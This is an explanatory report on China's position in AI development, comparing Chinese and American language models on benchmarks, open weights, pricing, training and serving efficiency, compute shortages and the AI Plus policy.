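# China's standing in AI: model quality, efficient and widely spread use of compute, and the evidence that would decide between them

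## What China leads in, and the terms needed to explain it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Chinese companies publish the best models that anyone can download and run, and some charge very little. In October, a Chinese model topped the usage ranking of a large online marketplace for AI. Observers disagree about how Chinese companies got this far with fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because people use words such as "ahead" and "efficient" to mean several different things.

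### Where China leads and where it does not

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines nine evaluations into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. GPT-6.2 Astra, also an American model, ranks first on another benchmark, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

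The best Chinese model on the index in October was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. It scored 46 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, 12 points behind the leader. Estimates of the gap vary widely, and Bloomberg Intelligence calculated one of about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Although K3.1 Pro trailed on the index's average, it had the highest score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a set of coding tasks called Terminal-Bench 4.0.

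China's lead is clearest in open-weight models. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine what it writes in response to an input. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can adapt the model to new uses and run it without using the developer's service, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains. Many people call these models "open source", which in AI mainly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) also notes. Few developers publish their training data and training code as well.

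In the October ranking, the top three open-weight models were all Chinese: K3.1 Pro, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, tied at 32. The lead is at least a year old. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese labs that ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes. But the lead partly reflects business strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that most of China's leading models are open, while most of the top American models are closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight ranking covers only models whose owners chose to give them away, so it leaves out most of the top American ones.

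The lead in price needs more qualification. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge separately for tokens the model reads (input) and tokens it writes (output). For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak hours, and double that at peak (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40, so its output tokens are about 67 times as expensive as V4.1 Flash's at off-peak hours and 33 times as expensive at peak. But K3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than V4.1 Flash, costs $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

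A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per finished task, because some models write far more than others to reach an answer. When Artificial Analysis compared models' scores with their cost per task in November, the models that no rival beat on both score and cost all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash handled more tokens in the 30 days to early October than any other model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models also accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Both measures are partial, because OpenRouter counts only its own traffic and a download count cannot show whether anyone ran the model.

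### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and then moved to their own designs, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Of the companies behind the best-known releases, DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

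- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history.
- First half of 2026: DeepSeek brought out V4, at first as a preview with open weights, as DeepSeek (2026) describes it. Z.ai brought out GLM-5.2.
- July 27, 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which at that time stood third on the Artificial Analysis index, Xinhua reported.
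- September 10, 2026: DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT License, which permits commercial use.
- October 23, 2026: Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users. The weights followed by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The releases have continued since. In early December, another startup, MiniMax, featured its new model M4 at an event in Shanghai. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it.

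### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long calculation that takes the tokens of a text so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts certain numbers in this calculation, called parameters.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model to be useful, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power put into post-training.

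Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The model computes one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as many per token because it also involves calculating how each parameter should change. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every request, so running a popular model can take more compute (processing capacity, counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations) in total than training it.

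A design called mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token. An ordinary model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. By the rule of two operations per parameter, a written token takes about 32 billion operations, compared with 1.1 trillion if all the parameters were active. The design doesn't reduce storage, because the routing component may select any expert for any token. Whoever runs the model must therefore keep all 552 billion parameters accessible to the chips, which is far more than an ordinary laptop can hold.

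The French company Mistral used the design in its Mixtral model before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 added a particularly effective version, with finer-grained experts and some experts that process every token. The design saves compute both in training and in running the model, which matters most to developers who are short of chips.

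### Quality, efficiency and scale

Four things tend to run together in discussions of China's position.

Model quality is the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve, regardless of cost. The definition sets cost aside because users of many current models can choose how much effort the model spends on a problem. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, with the same parameters throughout, scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A comparison of quality therefore has to use each model's highest setting.

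Training efficiency is the capability a developer reaches per unit of compute used to build a model. A better model doesn't by itself show that training became more efficient. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent and Kimi K3 scored 55.95 percent, but Moonshot used more compute to reach the higher score. Without knowing how much more, nobody outside the company can say whether its training efficiency improved.

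Serving efficiency is the output a model delivers per unit of compute used to run it. While a model works through a long document, it stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read so it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast chip memory for these results as the previous generation did. The same chips can therefore handle more conversations at once, but the quality of the answers doesn't improve.

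The scale of deployment is the amount of compute used to run models for users. A country could do well on this measure with middling models and inefficient software if it had enough chips and kept them in use.

Company announcements often blur these distinctions. Moonshot credited Kimi K3 with a 250 percent gain in "computing efficiency", and Yan credited M4 with a 55-fold rise in "overall efficiency" over two months. Neither figure, as reported by Xinhua and by Chi and Xu, separates efficiency in building a model from efficiency in running it, so neither is much use for comparing companies.

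A single identity connects serving efficiency and the scale of deployment with quality:

useful work = compute available × share of it in use × tokens per unit of compute × tasks solved per token

"Compute available" means the compute set aside for running models over some period, such as a day, and the result is the number of tasks solved in that period. Compute available and the share in use together make up the scale of deployment. Tokens per unit of compute is serving efficiency. Tasks solved per token depends on both quality and brevity, since a model that reasons at length solves fewer tasks per token than a terse one of equal ability. Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens in the index's evaluations, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million.

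Training efficiency affects two of the factors, though it isn't one itself. A developer that needs less compute to train a model has more left for serving. It can instead train a better model with the same compute, which raises the number of tasks solved per token.

Some invented numbers show how the factors can offset one another. Suppose an American operator has 100 chips that are busy half the time. Each chip produces a million tokens an hour while busy, and the model solves 20 tasks per million tokens, so the operator solves 1,000 tasks an hour. A Chinese operator has 25 chips and a weaker model that solves 12.5 tasks per million tokens. Its chips are busy 80 percent of the time and each produces 4 million tokens an hour while busy, so it also solves 1,000 tasks an hour. Equal totals therefore don't imply that the models are equally good or that the operators have the same number of chips.

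The share of compute in use is easy to overlook. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that China has built a great deal of computing capacity, but not all of it is yet as convenient for developers as American capacity. Chinese chips often run on different software systems, and developers lose time adapting their models to each. Counts of available compute include chips that sit idle for such reasons, so they overstate how much is being used.

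The identity treats tasks as interchangeable, so it fails for tasks that only the best model can do. Seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2 in all five attempts. For work like that, any of the seven will do, and the sensible choice is the cheapest. Artificial Analysis excludes those 30 questions and scores models on the other 40, where they differ. If a model never solves a given problem, its tasks solved per token is zero for that problem, and multiplying by more chips still gives zero. If a model solves a problem occasionally, an operator can get a solution through repeated attempts, provided that answers are easy to check, as they are for code that can be run against tests.

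The value of cheap, plentiful tokens therefore depends on how much valuable work the models that produce them can't do. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, which favors cheaper models. They also expect AI's economic impact to become even more concentrated in a few domains, and if those turn out to be the hardest, the advantage returns to whoever has the best model.

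### The competing explanations

One explanation of China's position is that its models have caught up in quality, so people choose them because they are about as good as the American ones. Another is that Chinese firms do more with less compute, both in training models and in running them, and spread the results more widely. A third is that much of the quality came from distilling American models, which means training Chinese models on their outputs. These explanations are compatible, and the Brookings commentary combines elements of all three. It puts some Chinese models close to the leading American ones, credits efficient design and wide adoption, and treats distillation as probably only part of the explanation.

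## The case that Chinese models have caught up in quality

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier, the level of the most capable public models. Days later Moonshot AI, a company of roughly 300 people, released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Most people who argue that Chinese models have caught up in quality start from K3. If they are right, developers choose Chinese models mainly for their quality and only secondarily for their low prices.

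### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. It is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, in which 16 of 896 experts work on each token, and it can take in a million tokens at once. Its American competitors were only weeks old. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol 7 days earlier, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 37 days earlier and Claude Opus 4.8 49 days earlier, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

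K3 did well in public rankings straight away. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that it took first place in web development on the voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with 1,678 points to Fable 5's 1,634. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall and largely confirmed Moonshot's own results in its tests, although K3 invented facts more often than its predecessor.

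*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post, reports the company's own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 outscores Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. These wins are spread unevenly across Moonshot's four categories of benchmark. In "agentic" tests, a model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

| Category | Tests | K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 | K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 ahead of Fable 5 |
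|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Moonshot could have chosen tests that suit K3, though some details of its launch post count against this. Moonshot wrote three of the 35 tests, and K3 came second on all three, behind Fable 5 on one and GPT-5.6 Sol on the other two. Developers can also raise a score through the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The choice of harness made little difference on the coding test DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with the one used for the official leaderboard.

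The selection of tests is a bigger problem. scaling01 points out that the 35 include no tests of cybersecurity, work with very long documents, or serious mathematics, while 24 are vision or agentic tests. K3 was weakest in the smallest category. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, compared with 49.8 for Opus 4.8 and 53.3 for Fable 5. Three more tests of that kind would have made the overall count look worse for K3. scaling01 concludes that K3's coding was comparable to the leading American models', but that the results can't show that K3 is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

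K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index only partly resolves the objection. Moonshot didn't choose those tests, but 58 percent of the index's weight at the time came from agentic work and short coding problems, where K3 was already strong.

In its launch post, Moonshot claimed less for K3 than some of the model's admirers did, ranking it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and acknowledging "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with both. But Moonshot does claim that K3 can do valuable engineering. It gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in K3's own development.

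### Weeks behind, or months

In "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the common view that the best Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months. He wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

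A common way to measure a capability lag is to ask how long ago the leading country had a model as good as the follower's newest one. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose release dates put the lag between 37 and 49 days, or five to seven weeks. scaling01 got about 2.9 months from the same index by fitting trend lines to both countries' models, a method that gives less weight to any single release. Another index, which accounts for the difficulty of each test, put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on preliminary scores.

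All these figures are measured from release dates, which can hide part of an American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, and the company launched the model on April 7 as part of a project named Glasswing. scaling01 estimates that it was well ahead of K3. Fedasiuk's claim is therefore easiest to defend if it is limited to models that anyone could use in July 2026 and to the tasks that Artificial Analysis measures.

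Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that distillation explains less of Chinese labs' recent performance than many in Washington would like to believe. For example, he describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. He makes this argument even though he accuses Chinese labs of extracting training data from American models by fraud and wants the US government to punish those responsible.

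Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has built open models, reached a similar view in his newsletter, Interconnects, though he was more cautious than Fedasiuk about the size of the gap. He put it at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. His main argument was about how Moonshot had narrowed it.

Lambert contrasted K3 with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. He argued that R1 succeeded because DeepSeek very quickly adopted one new idea, the reasoning model, while Moonshot had done all the work of building a leading model, from data and algorithms to the practice environments used in training. He said Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that K3 showed Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following".

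One of K3's design changes supports him. A model uses the text so far to generate each new token, and the usual method takes more and more computation as the text grows. Moonshot developed a method that takes less, called Kimi Delta Attention, and published it in a paper before using it in K3. Lambert traces related methods to academic work from late 2024 and notes that Alibaba and the American company Nvidia have adopted similar designs. Labs in both countries had yet to settle the problem, so Moonshot had no finished American solution to copy.

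Lambert also gave a reason to doubt that Chinese labs will overtake American ones. He thought American labs put much of their effort into attempting large advances without knowing what will work, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up, which takes fewer resources. A follower knows which abilities are achievable and roughly which approaches worked. That advantage shrinks as the follower catches up, so quickly approaching the frontier is weak evidence that a lab can advance it. Lambert expected American companies to keep making the best models, but he said this was not certain.

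### What the percentages measure

Two widely quoted figures put the gap at about 3 percent. They rest on different tests.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

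Arena's points come from votes. A visitor types a request, two models answer it without their names showing, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena then calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. If model A leads model B by *d* points, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model would have been preferred in about 56 percent of visitors' comparisons between the two in March. K3's 44-point lead over Fable 5 in web development also means that visitors would prefer K3 about 56 percent of the time.

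The win rate is more informative than the percentage gap because it depends only on the difference between scores, while the percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent.

The gap hasn't narrowed steadily either. By this measure, China had nearly caught up in February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model, but it was further behind a year later.

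A preference vote measures which answer people like, which may not be the correct one. Voters tend to favor long, neatly formatted answers. Stanford used Arena scores with "style control" on, which estimates and removes the effect of such features. No adjustment can correct for the fact that voters often can't tell which of two expert-level answers is right. When both models handle a request well, the vote is close to random, so everyday requests make the gap between strong models look smaller than it would on hard problems. Fable 5's large lead over K3 on Humanity's Last Exam is consistent with this.

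Developers can also tune their models for Arena. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that companies able to test several versions of a model privately can distort the ranking. They also found that training on more data of the kind Arena collects raises scores on tests derived from Arena. But this is no reason to think the ranking favors Chinese companies in particular. The best-known accusation of this kind was against Meta, an American company, which denied tuning its Llama 4 model improperly.

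The second figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May, 6 percent in June (TNW, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*) and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The October report, which gave the 3 percent figure, drew on LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth with a score of 81.1, while the top model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The 2.3-point difference is just under 3 percent of either score.

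Unlike an Arena score, a LiveBench score has a natural zero, so a percentage comparison makes more sense. The percentage still depends on whether one counts points earned or points lost. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost 14 percent more points.

The top six models were also within 2.3 points of one another, which suggests that LiveBench no longer separates strong models well. In October, Artificial Analysis gave V4.1 Flash 32 points and the leading model 58. This 45 percent gap is a better guide to general model quality than the 3 percent gap on LiveBench, because Artificial Analysis drops questions that leading models already solve. LiveBench may be the better guide for someone whose work resembles its questions.

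Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figures, said that V4.1 Flash was comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, but warned that such rankings change. The fall from 15 to 3 percent is decent evidence that Chinese models improved quickly on this kind of test during 2026, but poor evidence of how well they do the hardest work.

### More than one strong developer

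DeepSeek was harder to treat as an exception in 2026 than in early 2025, because other Chinese companies were also releasing strong models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew wide attention in June, particularly for coding, and K3 followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that LongCat-2.0, from the consumer-internet company Meituan, matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. Days after K3's launch, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8 Max Preview, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and claimed that only Fable 5 was better, according to NDTV. When Lambert ranked the world's labs by their best models that month, Moonshot came third and Z.ai fifth, both ahead of Google DeepMind in seventh, and Alibaba came eighth.

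Luck is a less likely explanation because China has several strong developers, and different companies have led at different times. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind. He named DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba among the developers in the global top tier.

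These successes aren't fully independent. Chinese labs publish their weights and many of their methods, so one lab's advance soon helps the rest. Several labs could also have copied the same American models. And having many strong labs is only weak evidence that China has the best one. On Arena in March, models from four Chinese developers scored between 1,424 and 1,464 points, while models from the four leading American companies all scored higher, between 1,481 and 1,503.

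### What would have to be true

Quality would explain China's position only if a Chinese model matched the best public American models on hard tasks, with every model at its highest effort setting. The tests would also have to be ones that the developers neither chose nor could prepare for. K3 came close in coding, but its own developer said it fell short overall.

Chinese models would also have to keep matching the American ones. Axios noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of their lead, and both companies have since released stronger models. By October even Moonshot's improved K3.1 Pro was well behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). A single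 release can widen or close a gap that small, so a comparison made in the week of a launch is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

Finally, customers would have to be choosing Chinese models for their quality. The usage figures so far are evidence against this. V4.1 Flash topped OpenRouter's ranking despite scoring far below the leading American models on the Artificial Analysis index. Its users evidently found it good enough, but that doesn't show that Chinese models have caught up, and its price probably explains much of its popularity. K3.1 Pro will be a better test, because it costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If developers who don't need open weights choose it over Sol, a lower price per token can't be the reason.

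## The case that the advantage lies in using less compute and spreading it more widely

V4.1 Flash became popular without being among the strongest models. That fits the view that Chinese firms' advantage lies in getting more work out of fewer chips and reaching more users. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts wrote in July that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. The analysts did not predict which approach would produce better results, TNW reported.

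The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese firms had fewer good chips than their American rivals.
2. The shortage pushed them toward methods that need less compute.
3. Those methods let them charge less and let their models run in more places.
4. Wide use, more than having the best model, decides which country leads.

Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese AI companies are short of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to the essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.

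Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argues that the shortage led Chinese labs to methods that need less compute. He said they found an efficient technique "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique" (quoted in Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The Brookings commentary describes several races, with Chinese firms competing on efficiency, adoption, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. Jeffrey Wu, a director at a Hong Kong venture capital firm, argues that wide use can matter more than quality. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, compares Chinese AI to the Chinese air conditioners that sold out in Europe during a heatwave because they were affordable, available and good enough.

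The fullest version of this case is in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong describes two feedback loops. In one, developers around the world adapt open Chinese models and publish the results, and Chinese labs build on one another's work. In the other, Chinese factories collect data as they use AI, and the data improves the models they use next.

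### Three ways to spread AI out

People who call Chinese AI "distributed" may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the argument needs different ones at different points.

Many companies can run the same model if its developer publishes the weights. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that requests brought Moonshot's chips close to capacity within 48 hours of K3's launch, and that the company stopped accepting new subscribers. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology policy, said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". A company with few chips can therefore have its model run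 on many more chips than it owns. Open weights don't reduce the compute that the model needs, so heavy use of K3 on American chips would show that K3 is popular, not that it is efficient.

A government or cloud company can also link many data centers and send work to whichever has free chips. This eases the shortage by raising the share of compute in use, and it works equally well for closed models. Luong cites a 2025 report that data centers in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three regions that offered cheap power to attract them, were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes central control over where data centers are built as the first step in China's effort to lower costs.

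Finally, small models can run on phones, robots and factory equipment. Quantization helps by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Luong's factory loop depends on running models on local equipment like this. A model that checks products on one assembly line can run on a machine beside the line, and it doesn't need a frontier model's abilities or the most advanced chips.

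### The AI Plus initiative

Chinese policy promotes all three arrangements. In August 2025 China's central government, the State Council (2025), issued its "Artificial Intelligence+" (AI Plus) plan to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

The plan calls for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables. The State Council doesn't specify what the percentages are shares of, so it will be hard to judge whether China has met the targets. If owning a device counts as adoption, people could bring the country closer to the targets by replacing their old phones, however little they used the AI in the new ones.

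The plan also calls for more efficient methods of training and running models, and for a national network that coordinates computing, data and electricity. It suggests that universities give students course credit for open-source contributions. The State Council wants scale as well as efficiency, since the plan also calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

*Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up plan for manufacturing translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". It also aims to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, along with specialized models for every sector.

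AI Plus can't explain how Chinese labs first became efficient, because it came seven months after DeepSeek released R1, although Luong traces its aims to a 2017 national AI plan. The policy is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what Chinese companies have achieved.

### Did the shortage make Chinese labs more efficient?

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, supports Burke's account. She said at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", so it had to focus on basic research and efficiency (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Burke's main example is attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others in the text. He said Chinese labs had cut the complexity of this calculation about tenfold.

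Azhar and Petrovic tried to estimate the overall effect after an American group visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organizations in a week. Their article, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), starts from scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with more compute, data and parameters. Given China's compute, these laws predict that its models would be more than two years behind. Azhar and Petrovic put the actual lag at six to eight months and estimate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability per unit of compute as the laws predict.

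The four-to-seven-fold estimate is a residual, so it includes anything besides compute that improved the models. Distillation alone could account for much of it. Epoch AI tentatively infers, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. The estimate therefore can't show that the shortage made Chinese researchers more inventive.

Epoch AI also makes the more basic objection that a more efficient method helps Chinese labs catch up only if it helps them more than it helps their rivals. If both sides adopt it, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. American labs can read Chinese papers and study the published models, while keeping many of their own methods secret. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, notes that American labs and chipmakers are also pursuing very low-precision number formats. Even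 Burke said that American labs used the inefficient technique only "initially".

A shortage of compute can also slow the search for better methods. Epoch AI reports that labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and some ideas show their value only at large scale. OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese labs also have to spend engineering time adapting models to domestic chips.

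Defenders can reply that the shortage changed what Chinese labs chose to work on. Chan says efficiency is much more central to their research than to American labs' research, largely out of necessity. Epoch AI grants that labs with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a lab with an enormous training run may prefer a proven method because a failure would cost much more.

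The compute shortage probably pushed Chinese research toward efficiency, but there is only weak evidence that it gave Chinese labs a lasting lead in efficiency. In April, Epoch AI judged that labs with a tenth of the compute probably couldn't fully make up the difference. Three months later, K3 came closer to the frontier than that judgment would suggest, but the gap had widened again by October.

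### From cheaper methods to lower prices

Cheaper methods reduce the cost of each token, but Chinese models would probably have low prices for other reasons even if they were only as efficient as American ones. Fortune (2026) notes that power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States. Luong adds that some Chinese provinces have offered to cut data centers' power bills by as much as half, that Beijing subsidizes the use of models, and that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

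Prices also vary widely among Chinese companies. In July, according to Gordon, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and K3 cost $15, while Fable 5 cost $50. K3 cost about 17 times as much as V4, but Fable 5 cost only about three times as much as K3. All three Chinese developers faced restrictions on American chips, so the shortage can't by itself explain why one charged so much less than another.

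Open weights don't make a model free to use either. A company that downloads K3 still has to rent or buy the chips to run it, and it needs more technical skill than a customer who pays for a finished service. The claim that more efficient methods let models run in more places is most convincing for small models, which can run on hardware that companies and households already own.

### Does wide use decide who leads?

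Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described a fear in Silicon Valley that building the smartest models might no longer be enough to win. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made a historical argument that supports this concern. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding uses cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan to argue that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how widely a country spreads new technologies through its economy.

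But Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, doubts that China is good at spreading AI, pointing to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage here, because more recent surveys of AI use in China and the United States contradict one another. Luong acknowledges that American products still led in most categories of AI application at the end of 2025, including chatbots and coding assistants.

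Spreading AI also takes compute, which China is short of. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the compute available to run them. It estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China and could therefore run about ten times as many. Even if Chinese operators had equally good models, got four times as many tokens from each unit of compute, and kept twice as large a share of it in use, they would do only 80 percent as much work as American operators.

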